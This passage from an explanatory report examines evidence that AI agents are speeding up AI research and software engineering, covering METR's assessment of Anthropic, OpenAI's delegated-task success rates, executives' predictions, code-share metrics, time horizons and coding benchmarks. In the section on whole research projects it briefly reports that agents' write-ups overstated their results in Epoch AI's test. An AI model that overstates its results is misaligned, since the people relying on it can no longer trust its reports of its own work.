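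The later steps are much less certain. New ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to find the easy ones first, so progress accelerates only if each round improves the agents enough to outweigh that growing difficulty. Otherwise, the firms get a useful tool and a temporary boost.

Computing power is one place where the cycle could stall. Testing an idea for training a model usually means training one, and agents that design ten times as many experiments still have to wait for chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

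*speed of research ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)*

In this model, ten times as much labour with the same chips makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, since √10 ≈ 3.2.

Another limit is the work that agents can't do. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Besides coding, they include deciding what to work on, analysing results and communicating them. Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if this other work is a strict bottleneck, it caps the gain from faster coding, as the human steps did with the calendar bug. If it took up half of researchers' time before agents arrived, output could at most double. For the same reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

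Agents might also run thousands of experiments on a question that wasn't worth asking. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what OpenAI's researchers had agents write in August 2026. People were still choosing the questions, either because agents were bad at it or because researchers didn't want to let agents do it.

Someone then has to check the results. On 6 October OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, but testing a claim that a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times larger may need an enormously expensive training run.

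Nobody knows how these forces balance. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that both sides of the debate rely on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the cycle has started comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

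METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The published estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, was that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

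METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR didn't run an experiment in which some teams worked without AI, so it inferred the cause from timing, internal data and interviews.

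Cotra, who works at METR and had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still adds one, better methods must contribute three to reach a total of four, so they must advance three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Under her square-root formula, with the same chips for experiments, that takes between four (2²) and nine (3²) times as much labour. She raises the figure to roughly ten because the easy ideas are running out.

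Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as twelve in informal polls, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. Her result also depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the same reasoning would require between eight (2³) and 27 (3³) times as much.

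Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't see why METR thought the acceleration might continue. He also pointed out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the conclusion.

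Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

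METR also found that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So even if Anthropic is moving twice as fast, people are still directing the work.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

In a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, The Rundown AI reported.

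These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not all of their work. A researcher who has learned what agents are good at will hand over more of those tasks, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. OpenAI acknowledged that its mix of tasks had changed. Changes in what people delegate could also lower the rate, since people who trust agents more may give them harder problems.

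Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Inference code has to be fast and correct on particular chips while many people use it at once. That is probably harder to capture in a quick test than whether a function returns the right answer. The high failure rate suggests that being able to check the result isn't enough to make coding easy for AI.

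The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and their useful research output could be growing much more slowly. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its staff have less reason than customers to limit their use.

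The researchers themselves seem to value the agents. A survey put a hypothetical choice to 101 people, and the median answer was that having frontier agents for three months would be worth losing 40% of the team. In interviews, people complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

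In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as its target date for an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision. "Can carry out" is a generous standard, since a month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents were still failing about two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody helped them. They did better with help, and over the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

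### Tests of whole research projects

Agents have done much worse in tests of whether they can do research from beginning to end. Epoch AI tested whether a model could invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that it had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human technique.

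This was a hard test because Epoch compared the agents with a human idea that had already succeeded. Most researchers who spent a few thousand dollars looking for a new training method would probably not match it either. The comparison also covered only one technique, so agents might do better or worse on another.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers couldn't have been in the agents' training data, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the research and rejected both pieces. Two papers is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard on an answer that differs from their own, though they also know better than anyone which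 approaches lead nowhere. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents the study as a response to benchmarks that measure only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

These results are consistent with METR's estimate. METR estimated how fast a whole company was moving when people chose the questions and agents did much of the work, while Epoch and Kirgis tested what agents could achieve when they had to choose the approach themselves. A firm could double its pace with agents that would fail both tests. To go much faster, it would probably need agents that could pass them, because otherwise the rest of the work would have to wait for human judgement.

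The negative results may also go out of date quickly. By Anthropic's own count, which relies partly on Claude's ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising.

In the Kirgis study, the agents finished the engineering but failed at other parts of the research, which is more comforting for researchers than for engineers. But code for a research paper only has to work for a few people over a few weeks. It doesn't have to move millions of customers' meetings to a new format without losing any, or keep running for years after its author has left.

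## What have executives predicted about engineers, and were they right?

Executives who predicted that AI would write most of the code were roughly right about the leading AI firms, though some expected it months too early. They were much less accurate about other firms. Predictions that AI would do an engineer's whole job have not come true so far, but most of their deadlines have not passed.

| Who and when | What they predicted | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
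|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services, June 2024 | Possibly, most developers not coding | June 2026, "or some amount of time" | Close to true at AI labs, probably false for most developers |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed, then probably true at Anthropic some months late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Perhaps AI writing essentially all code | March 2026 | False for the industry |
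| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta, April 2025 | AI writing most of the code for Meta's own AI agents | April to October 2026 | Likely but unconfirmed |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | An AI that outdoes the best engineers at coding | March 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Perhaps AI doing most or all of an engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, and unlikely to arrive on time |
| Boris Cherny, Anthropic, February 2026 | The title "software engineer" could disappear | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |

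### Predictions about who writes the code

Garman had just become chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, when he spoke to staff in June 2024. According to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Cloud CEO Predicts a Future Where Most Software Engineers Don’t Code*, he said in a recording obtained by Business Insider that it was "possible that most developers are not coding" in 24 months, but that he couldn't say exactly when. *Amazon cloud chief* (2024) left out "possible" in its opening line, but reported that he expected AI to create opportunities for developers, not replace them.

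Garman's prediction can't really fail, because he said only that the change was possible and didn't commit to a date. If we hold him to the 24 months anyway, the result depends on which developers we look at. By May 2026 the vast majority of the people Jack Clark met around the AI labs were coding entirely through AI. Elsewhere, people still wrote a good deal of their code themselves. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey of developers and their managers by the code-checking company Sonar. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, and they expected 55% for 2026. Everyone in the survey had used AI at work in the past year, so the average for all developers was probably lower.

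Amodei gave a firmer date in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He immediately added that programmers would still have to decide what the app was for, make the overall design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). A photo caption in Fortune (2025) omitted the "may" and stated that AI would write all code within a year.

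Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, took the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own. A little over seven months after the prediction, Redwood estimated from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that someone runs once and throws away, but few people would count those as an engineer's output.

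Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software firm Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all its code, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News reports mostly carried the first answer.

Redwood guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months, or until between December 2025 and June 2026, which looks about right. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged that the prediction had turned out "largely true" at Anthropic, and cited the company's statement that Claude had written almost all of a new product, Claude Cowork. One product is weak evidence about a whole company, but Clark's account from four months later supports the same conclusion. The prediction was badly wrong for code in general, as Fortune put AI's share at most other businesses at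 about 20% to 40%.

The miss should count only modestly against Amodei. Redwood reasoned that someone who says "three to six months" probably thinks success within six months is about 65% likely, which leaves 35% for a miss. The post's author had expected a miss and claimed "a little over 1 bit" of credit over Amodei. One bit is the credit for calling one coin toss correctly. It corresponds to a factor of two, so the author had given the miss a bit more than twice Amodei's probability, or upwards of 70%.

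In April 2025, Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta was building a coding agent and a research agent to improve Llama, its family of models at the time. He guessed that in 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", which did not include the code behind Instagram and WhatsApp. The podcast headed the interview with the broader claim that AI would write most of Meta's code within 18 months.

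He was probably right about that smaller body of code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year, though this was only a target. The people building coding agents also tend to be the first to use them. Zuckerberg also predicted that the agent would write better code than "the average very good person on the team", and counting lines can't show whether it does.

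Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts, because in January he had expected a mid-level AI engineer in 2025 and by April the date had become mid-2026 at the earliest. This is a bit unfair. In January he predicted that such a system would exist, and in April that it would write most of the code for a project and outdo very good engineers. A firm could easily have the first a year before the second.

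In the same interview he described a bottleneck similar to the shortage of chips for AI experiments. He said Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas for ranking ads than it could test, because each test also needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users. AI's ideas would therefore not help until they were better than the ones people were already testing.

### Predictions about the whole job

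Amodei went much further at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", according to the forum's transcript. For the late calendar reminders, end-to-end work includes finding the cause, agreeing what the app should do, writing the fix and watching the release.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (2026) dates the remark to 20 January 2026, so its deadline is 20 January 2027. According to the headline, the profession could disappear, which Amodei had not said in that sentence. Fortune (2026) reported that he had said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. Reporters had left out the "might" and the "most", as they had with Zuckerberg a year earlier.

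Anthropic's own figures suggest that he will be late again. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and at that pace it would still lead slightly less than half in January. A person supervises even that work, and in October OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted without help. AI seems unlikely to be doing "most" of engineers' work by January, and very unlikely to be doing "all" of it. Both companies' figures include work other than software engineering, so they are an imperfect test of his prediction.

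A month after Davos, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, suggested that the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). With less than four weeks left in the year, employers still use it. Even if the prediction had come true, we wouldn't have learned much, because a firm can rename all its engineers "builders" without changing their work or how many it employs.

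Forecasters outside the companies have set clearer milestones. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, depicts a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In December 2025, members of the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. They had become less confident that partly automated research would speed up progress much before then. In 2026, after rapid progress, they moved their dates earlier.

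These swings show how uncertain the date is, even for people who work on it full time. The authors gave a reason for each revision, which makes them easier to hold to account than most executives. Their milestone is much harder to reach than Zuckerberg's AI engineer in that it requires an AI better than the best engineers, but easier in that it covers only coding tasks. A superhuman coder might still be poor at deciding whether to fix the calendar bug this week.

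### Executives who expected to keep hiring engineers

Several of the same people expected engineers to stay in demand, at least for a while. Amodei argued in March 2025 that AI makes programmers more productive as long as they do some small part of the job better than it does. He predicted that AI would eventually take over "all those little islands" of human work, but didn't say when. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery that month, Sam Altman said he expected each engineer to do much more for a time, after which companies might need fewer of them.

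Garman became a well-known defender of junior engineers. In August 2025 he called replacing them with AI one of the dumbest ideas he had heard. He argued that juniors cost the least and take to AI tools most readily, and that a company that stops hiring them will have no experienced engineers in ten years. This is consistent with his 2024 prediction that developers would stop coding, since he did not predict that Amazon would stop employing them.

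Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Google planned to hire more engineers the following year because it could now build more (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, 2025). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has sounded less consistent. In 2024 he suggested that young people consider biology, education, manufacturing or farming over coding, according to Windows Central's *Is software engineering dead in the water?* (2025). In November 2025 he urged Nvidia's staff to automate every task they could and promised that they would still have work.

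Windows Central also quotes Benioff as saying he was "seriously debating" whether Salesforce should hire any engineers in 2025, because its agents had made the existing ones so productive. This remark was about employment, but he was weighing a decision, not making a forecast. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described a future in which companies build swarms of agents to help with their work. That could happen whether companies employ more engineers or fewer.

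Of these remarks, only Pichai's hiring plan both had a date and was specific enough to judge right or wrong. Executives' statements about jobs have mostly been vaguer than the headlines about those statements.

### How firms count the code that AI writes

The figures that executives quote as evidence have the opposite problem. They look exact, but the firms count different things.

| Firm | Figure | What it covers |
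|---|---|---|
| Google | 75%, April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30%, April 2025 | Code "inside of our repos", for some projects |
| Meta | A level similar to Google's, by mid-2026 | A target, not a measurement |
| Anthropic | About 50%, autumn 2025 | Redwood's estimate for merged lines |

Google has published the longest series of figures on AI-generated code. Pichai put the share at about a quarter in 2024 and "well over 30 percent" in April 2025. The company's finance chief said "nearly half" late that year, and Pichai announced 75% in April 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *'Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated'* (2026).

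The meaning of the number may have shifted along the way. Google's research blog explained in 2024 how it measured the share of code that came from autocomplete:

*AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)*

If an engineer accepts a 300-character suggestion and types another 300 characters, Google's formula counts the code as 50% AI-generated. The formula ignores pasted code, and it counts accepted suggestions in full even if the engineer then rewrites them. In the Fridman interview, excerpted by Amplenote, Pichai said that around 30% of code "uses" AI-generated suggestions "or whatever it is". By April 2026 he was describing engineers who supervise teams of agents. A formula based on accepted suggestions doesn't suit agents that write whole files, so Google has probably had to change its method, which may explain part of the rise from 30% to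 75%.

Microsoft's figure is older and less precise. In April 2025, on stage with Zuckerberg at a Meta conference, Nadella said that "software" had written 20% to 30% of the code "inside of our repos". Taken literally, that includes code kept from past decades, which would make the figure surprisingly high, so he more likely meant new code. "Software" could also include ordinary programs without AI, which have generated routine code for a long time. Zuckerberg said at the same event that he didn't have Meta's figure to hand, but was betting that AI would do perhaps half of the company's development within the next year.

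Surveys define AI's share of code in still other ways. Sonar asked individuals about their own contributions. The software company New Relic surveyed 200 managers at larger US firms that already used AI, and 67% of them said that AI generated or "significantly refactored" between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. Refactoring means reorganising existing code without changing what it does, so a line that a person wrote and AI later tidied could count towards AI's share. EconoTimes rightly warns against averaging these numbers into a figure for the whole industry.

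A high share doesn't show that a firm's AI is especially good either, because the share depends heavily on how much staff use AI and what they use it for. Three months after announcing a 75% share, Pichai conceded that Google needed to improve at coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*).

By October, Pichai had given up on the measure. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that when he was asked for an updated number, he called it "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. He pointed instead to rollbacks, or releases that engineers have to undo, which had fallen by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model.

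Rollbacks are a better measure because they are some evidence of whether the code works. But four weeks is short, since a bad fix for something like the calendar bug can go unnoticed for months. We would also need to know whether engineers were releasing the same kinds of changes as before.

### How AI can write 90% of the lines and leave most of the work

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing 1,000 lines of code. The engineer spends the other 30 finding the causes of bugs, agreeing on what to build, reviewing colleagues' changes, releasing software and dealing with whatever breaks.

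Now an agent writes 900 of the 1,000 lines. The engineer writes the remaining 100 in an hour, and spends two hours instructing the agent and three checking its code. The week's work takes 30 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 36 hours. The engineer's hours fall by only 10%, even though AI wrote 90% of the lines. If the engineer fills the spare time with more of the same work, output rises by about 11% (40 ÷ 36 ≈ 1.11).

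The numbers are made up, but the result is plausible. Pichai estimated in the Fridman interview that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster, at a time when around 30% of the company's code used AI suggestions.

The share can also rise without AI taking over any of the old work. Redwood points out that AI lets people easily produce large amounts of low-value code. If our engineer still writes all 1,000 lines by hand, and an agent adds 9,000 lines of charts and dashboards that nobody would have bothered to build before, AI's share is again 90%, but the engineer has saved no time.

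Redwood guessed that even a true 90% at Anthropic would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader replied that anything below four times would be surprising, because good companies hold engineers responsible for the quality of what they merge, which should keep the low-value code out. The disagreement turns largely on how much of the job is writing code. If writing takes up a fraction *f* of an engineer's time, and AI does 90% of it at no cost in instructions or checking, then:

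*speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9f)*

In the example *f* is a quarter, so the speed-up could never exceed about 1.3. To reach four, *f* would have to be about 83%, which would leave less than seven hours a week for everything else. Few mid-level engineers have so little other work. The reader could still be right if agents also took over the diagnosis and testing, but that gain would come from work the share of lines doesn't measure.

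### Do incentives explain the errors?

The predictions that have missed expected change too soon, as we'd expect from people with something to sell. Amodei sells a coding agent, Benioff sells business agents and Huang sells the chips those agents run on. Engadget called such forecasts "at best, advertisements for technologies that don't yet exist". Redwood, which is more sympathetic to Amodei, still noted that he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and his own prediction look correct.

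Incentives explain the later claim that the forecast was "absolutely true" better than they explain the forecast itself. A six-month forecast is risky advertising, because customers will still be around to see it fail. Saying afterwards that it came true is much safer, since hardly anyone outside the company can check. A sales motive also fits Garman's case poorly, because he was talking privately to his own staff, though he may have wanted them to learn the new tools quickly.

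A simpler explanation for much of the error is that executives generalise from their own companies. Amodei introduced his 90% forecast with the words "what we are finding". Anthropic's engineers have the newest models, a young codebase and colleagues who built the tools, while engineers at a bank with a thirty-year-old payments system have none of these. Amodei was off by perhaps six to nine months about Anthropic, but most other businesses were still far below 90% when Fortune looked.

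Short deadlines also make ordinary uncertainty look worse. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. A one-year error hardly matters in a ten-year forecast, but it is at least twice as long as a three-to-six-month forecast. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. This fits the 90% prediction well if we apply the prediction to Anthropic alone.

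The rule helps less with predictions about the whole job, because none of those has come true yet and we can't tell how late they will be. Redwood advised giving little weight to Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks and more to precise claims in official documents, where more people check the wording. Anthropic's count of the work that Claude leads is closer to that standard than anything Amodei said on stage, because it comes with a definition and measures whole tasks instead of lines of code.

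## How much of an engineer's work can coding agents do?

The best coding agents can now finish most self-contained programming tasks that would take a skilled person a working day, if the instructions are clear and a computer can check the result. They are less reliable at work that needs judgement or knowledge of a firm's history, and a mid-level engineer's job includes plenty of both. Tests of whole tasks are better evidence of how much of the job agents can do than the share of code AI writes, but most of these tests cover the parts that are easiest to measure.

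### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of these measures is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluator calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task (√(1 × 4) = 2).
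2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. It can be written as:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)*

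Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half for any *k*. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in another year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

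That projection is sensitive to the doubling rate. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, and a year at this slower pace would give about 195 hours. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how easily a single result can mislead. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March this felt much too conservative to her, because a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours, while its predecessor, released ten weeks earlier, had managed about five (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure was close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

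The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed how long many of those would take a person instead of measuring it. In May it began warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks at the time, which is partly why the newer set matters.

The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January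 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new figures generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 30-minute mark, so their recent doublings are more impressive than some of the early ones.

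### What a 27-hour horizon leaves out

People who share METR's graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. An engineer who failed at half of their assignments would soon lose the job, so a success rate above 50% is a better guide to replacement.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so the ratio has probably not changed much. If it still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%, and a 270-hour horizon to about 49 hours. For the 27-hour horizon, the same curve (with *k* at about 0.8) gives about 45 minutes at 95%, but this is a rough guess because small errors in the curve matter more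 at high success rates.

Agents are more useful than one would expect from these numbers because their failures aren't random. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learns which tasks an agent reliably finishes can delegate those and keep the others. This doesn't help a firm that wants the agent to take whatever task is next in the queue.

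METR's tasks also come with everything needed to solve them. That is fair to both the agents and the people METR times, but those people, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, take longer than someone who knows the project. A freelancer might spend a day fixing the late calendar reminders, mostly working out how the app stores meetings, while an engineer on the team might need an hour. An agent that can do a day of the freelancer's work may therefore save the team only an hour.

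Real work is messier, too. METR found in its original research that agents did worse on messier tasks, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The November update added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is quite close to what engineers do, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though few engineers do this at work. These results fit Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration in AI was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

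In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times the central estimate for work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

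Much of that gap seems to come from the extrapolation. METR's November measurement was about 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests five hours at 80%. But that is still 25 times the OpenAI figure.

Naam also considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If one task in ten can't be done as described, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89), which could greatly shorten its measured horizon. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. OpenAI's data also covers research tasks, which are probably harder to specify than ordinary bug fixes. These points could explain much of the difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

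### Coding benchmarks since SWE-bench

Before time horizons, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Fixing these bugs is closer to an engineer's work than writing a short function from a description, because the model has to find the fault in a large codebase. A comment under tdo's post put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. The trend in the *AI 2027* scenario required 85% by the end of that month, so progress on this benchmark was slower than the scenario forecast.

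Harder benchmarks followed. SWE-Bench Pro uses longer problems, and in Terminal-Bench agents carry out multi-step tasks by typing commands. The scores below come from tdo's thread, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, and MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents.

| Benchmark | High score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | About 75%, August 2025 | Almost certainly by now |
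| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Probably close |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not in September |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. The top score may stay below 100% because some of the remaining problems are faulty, such as a bug report that omits a detail the tests require. Flawed benchmarks seem to be common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough published information to judge the other four.

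The rankings also depend on the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering, and it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, 57.9% to 55.8%. But Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee combined several software engineering benchmarks in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and put Fable 5.1 ahead, 167 points to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx's 206 tasks from 11 fields, but called it "bad at software engineering". Evidently, a model can improve a lot in general without improving as much at an engineer's work.

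### Would a maintainer merge the code?

The people who maintain a codebase have to keep working with the code they merge, so they look for more than passing tests. A maintainer might reject a working fix for the calendar bug because it lacks a test for the autumn clock change or rewrites three files when one would do. If the team accepted fifty such changes, each later bug would take longer to find.

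METR found that agents' performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole rather than scoring it automatically. Its 2025 trial on real software tasks also suggested this. Agents have become far more capable since then, but some gap between the two measures is likely to remain, because a reviewer can reject code that passes the tests but will seldom accept code that fails them. A model with a 27-hour horizon would have a shorter one if success meant writing code that a maintainer would merge.

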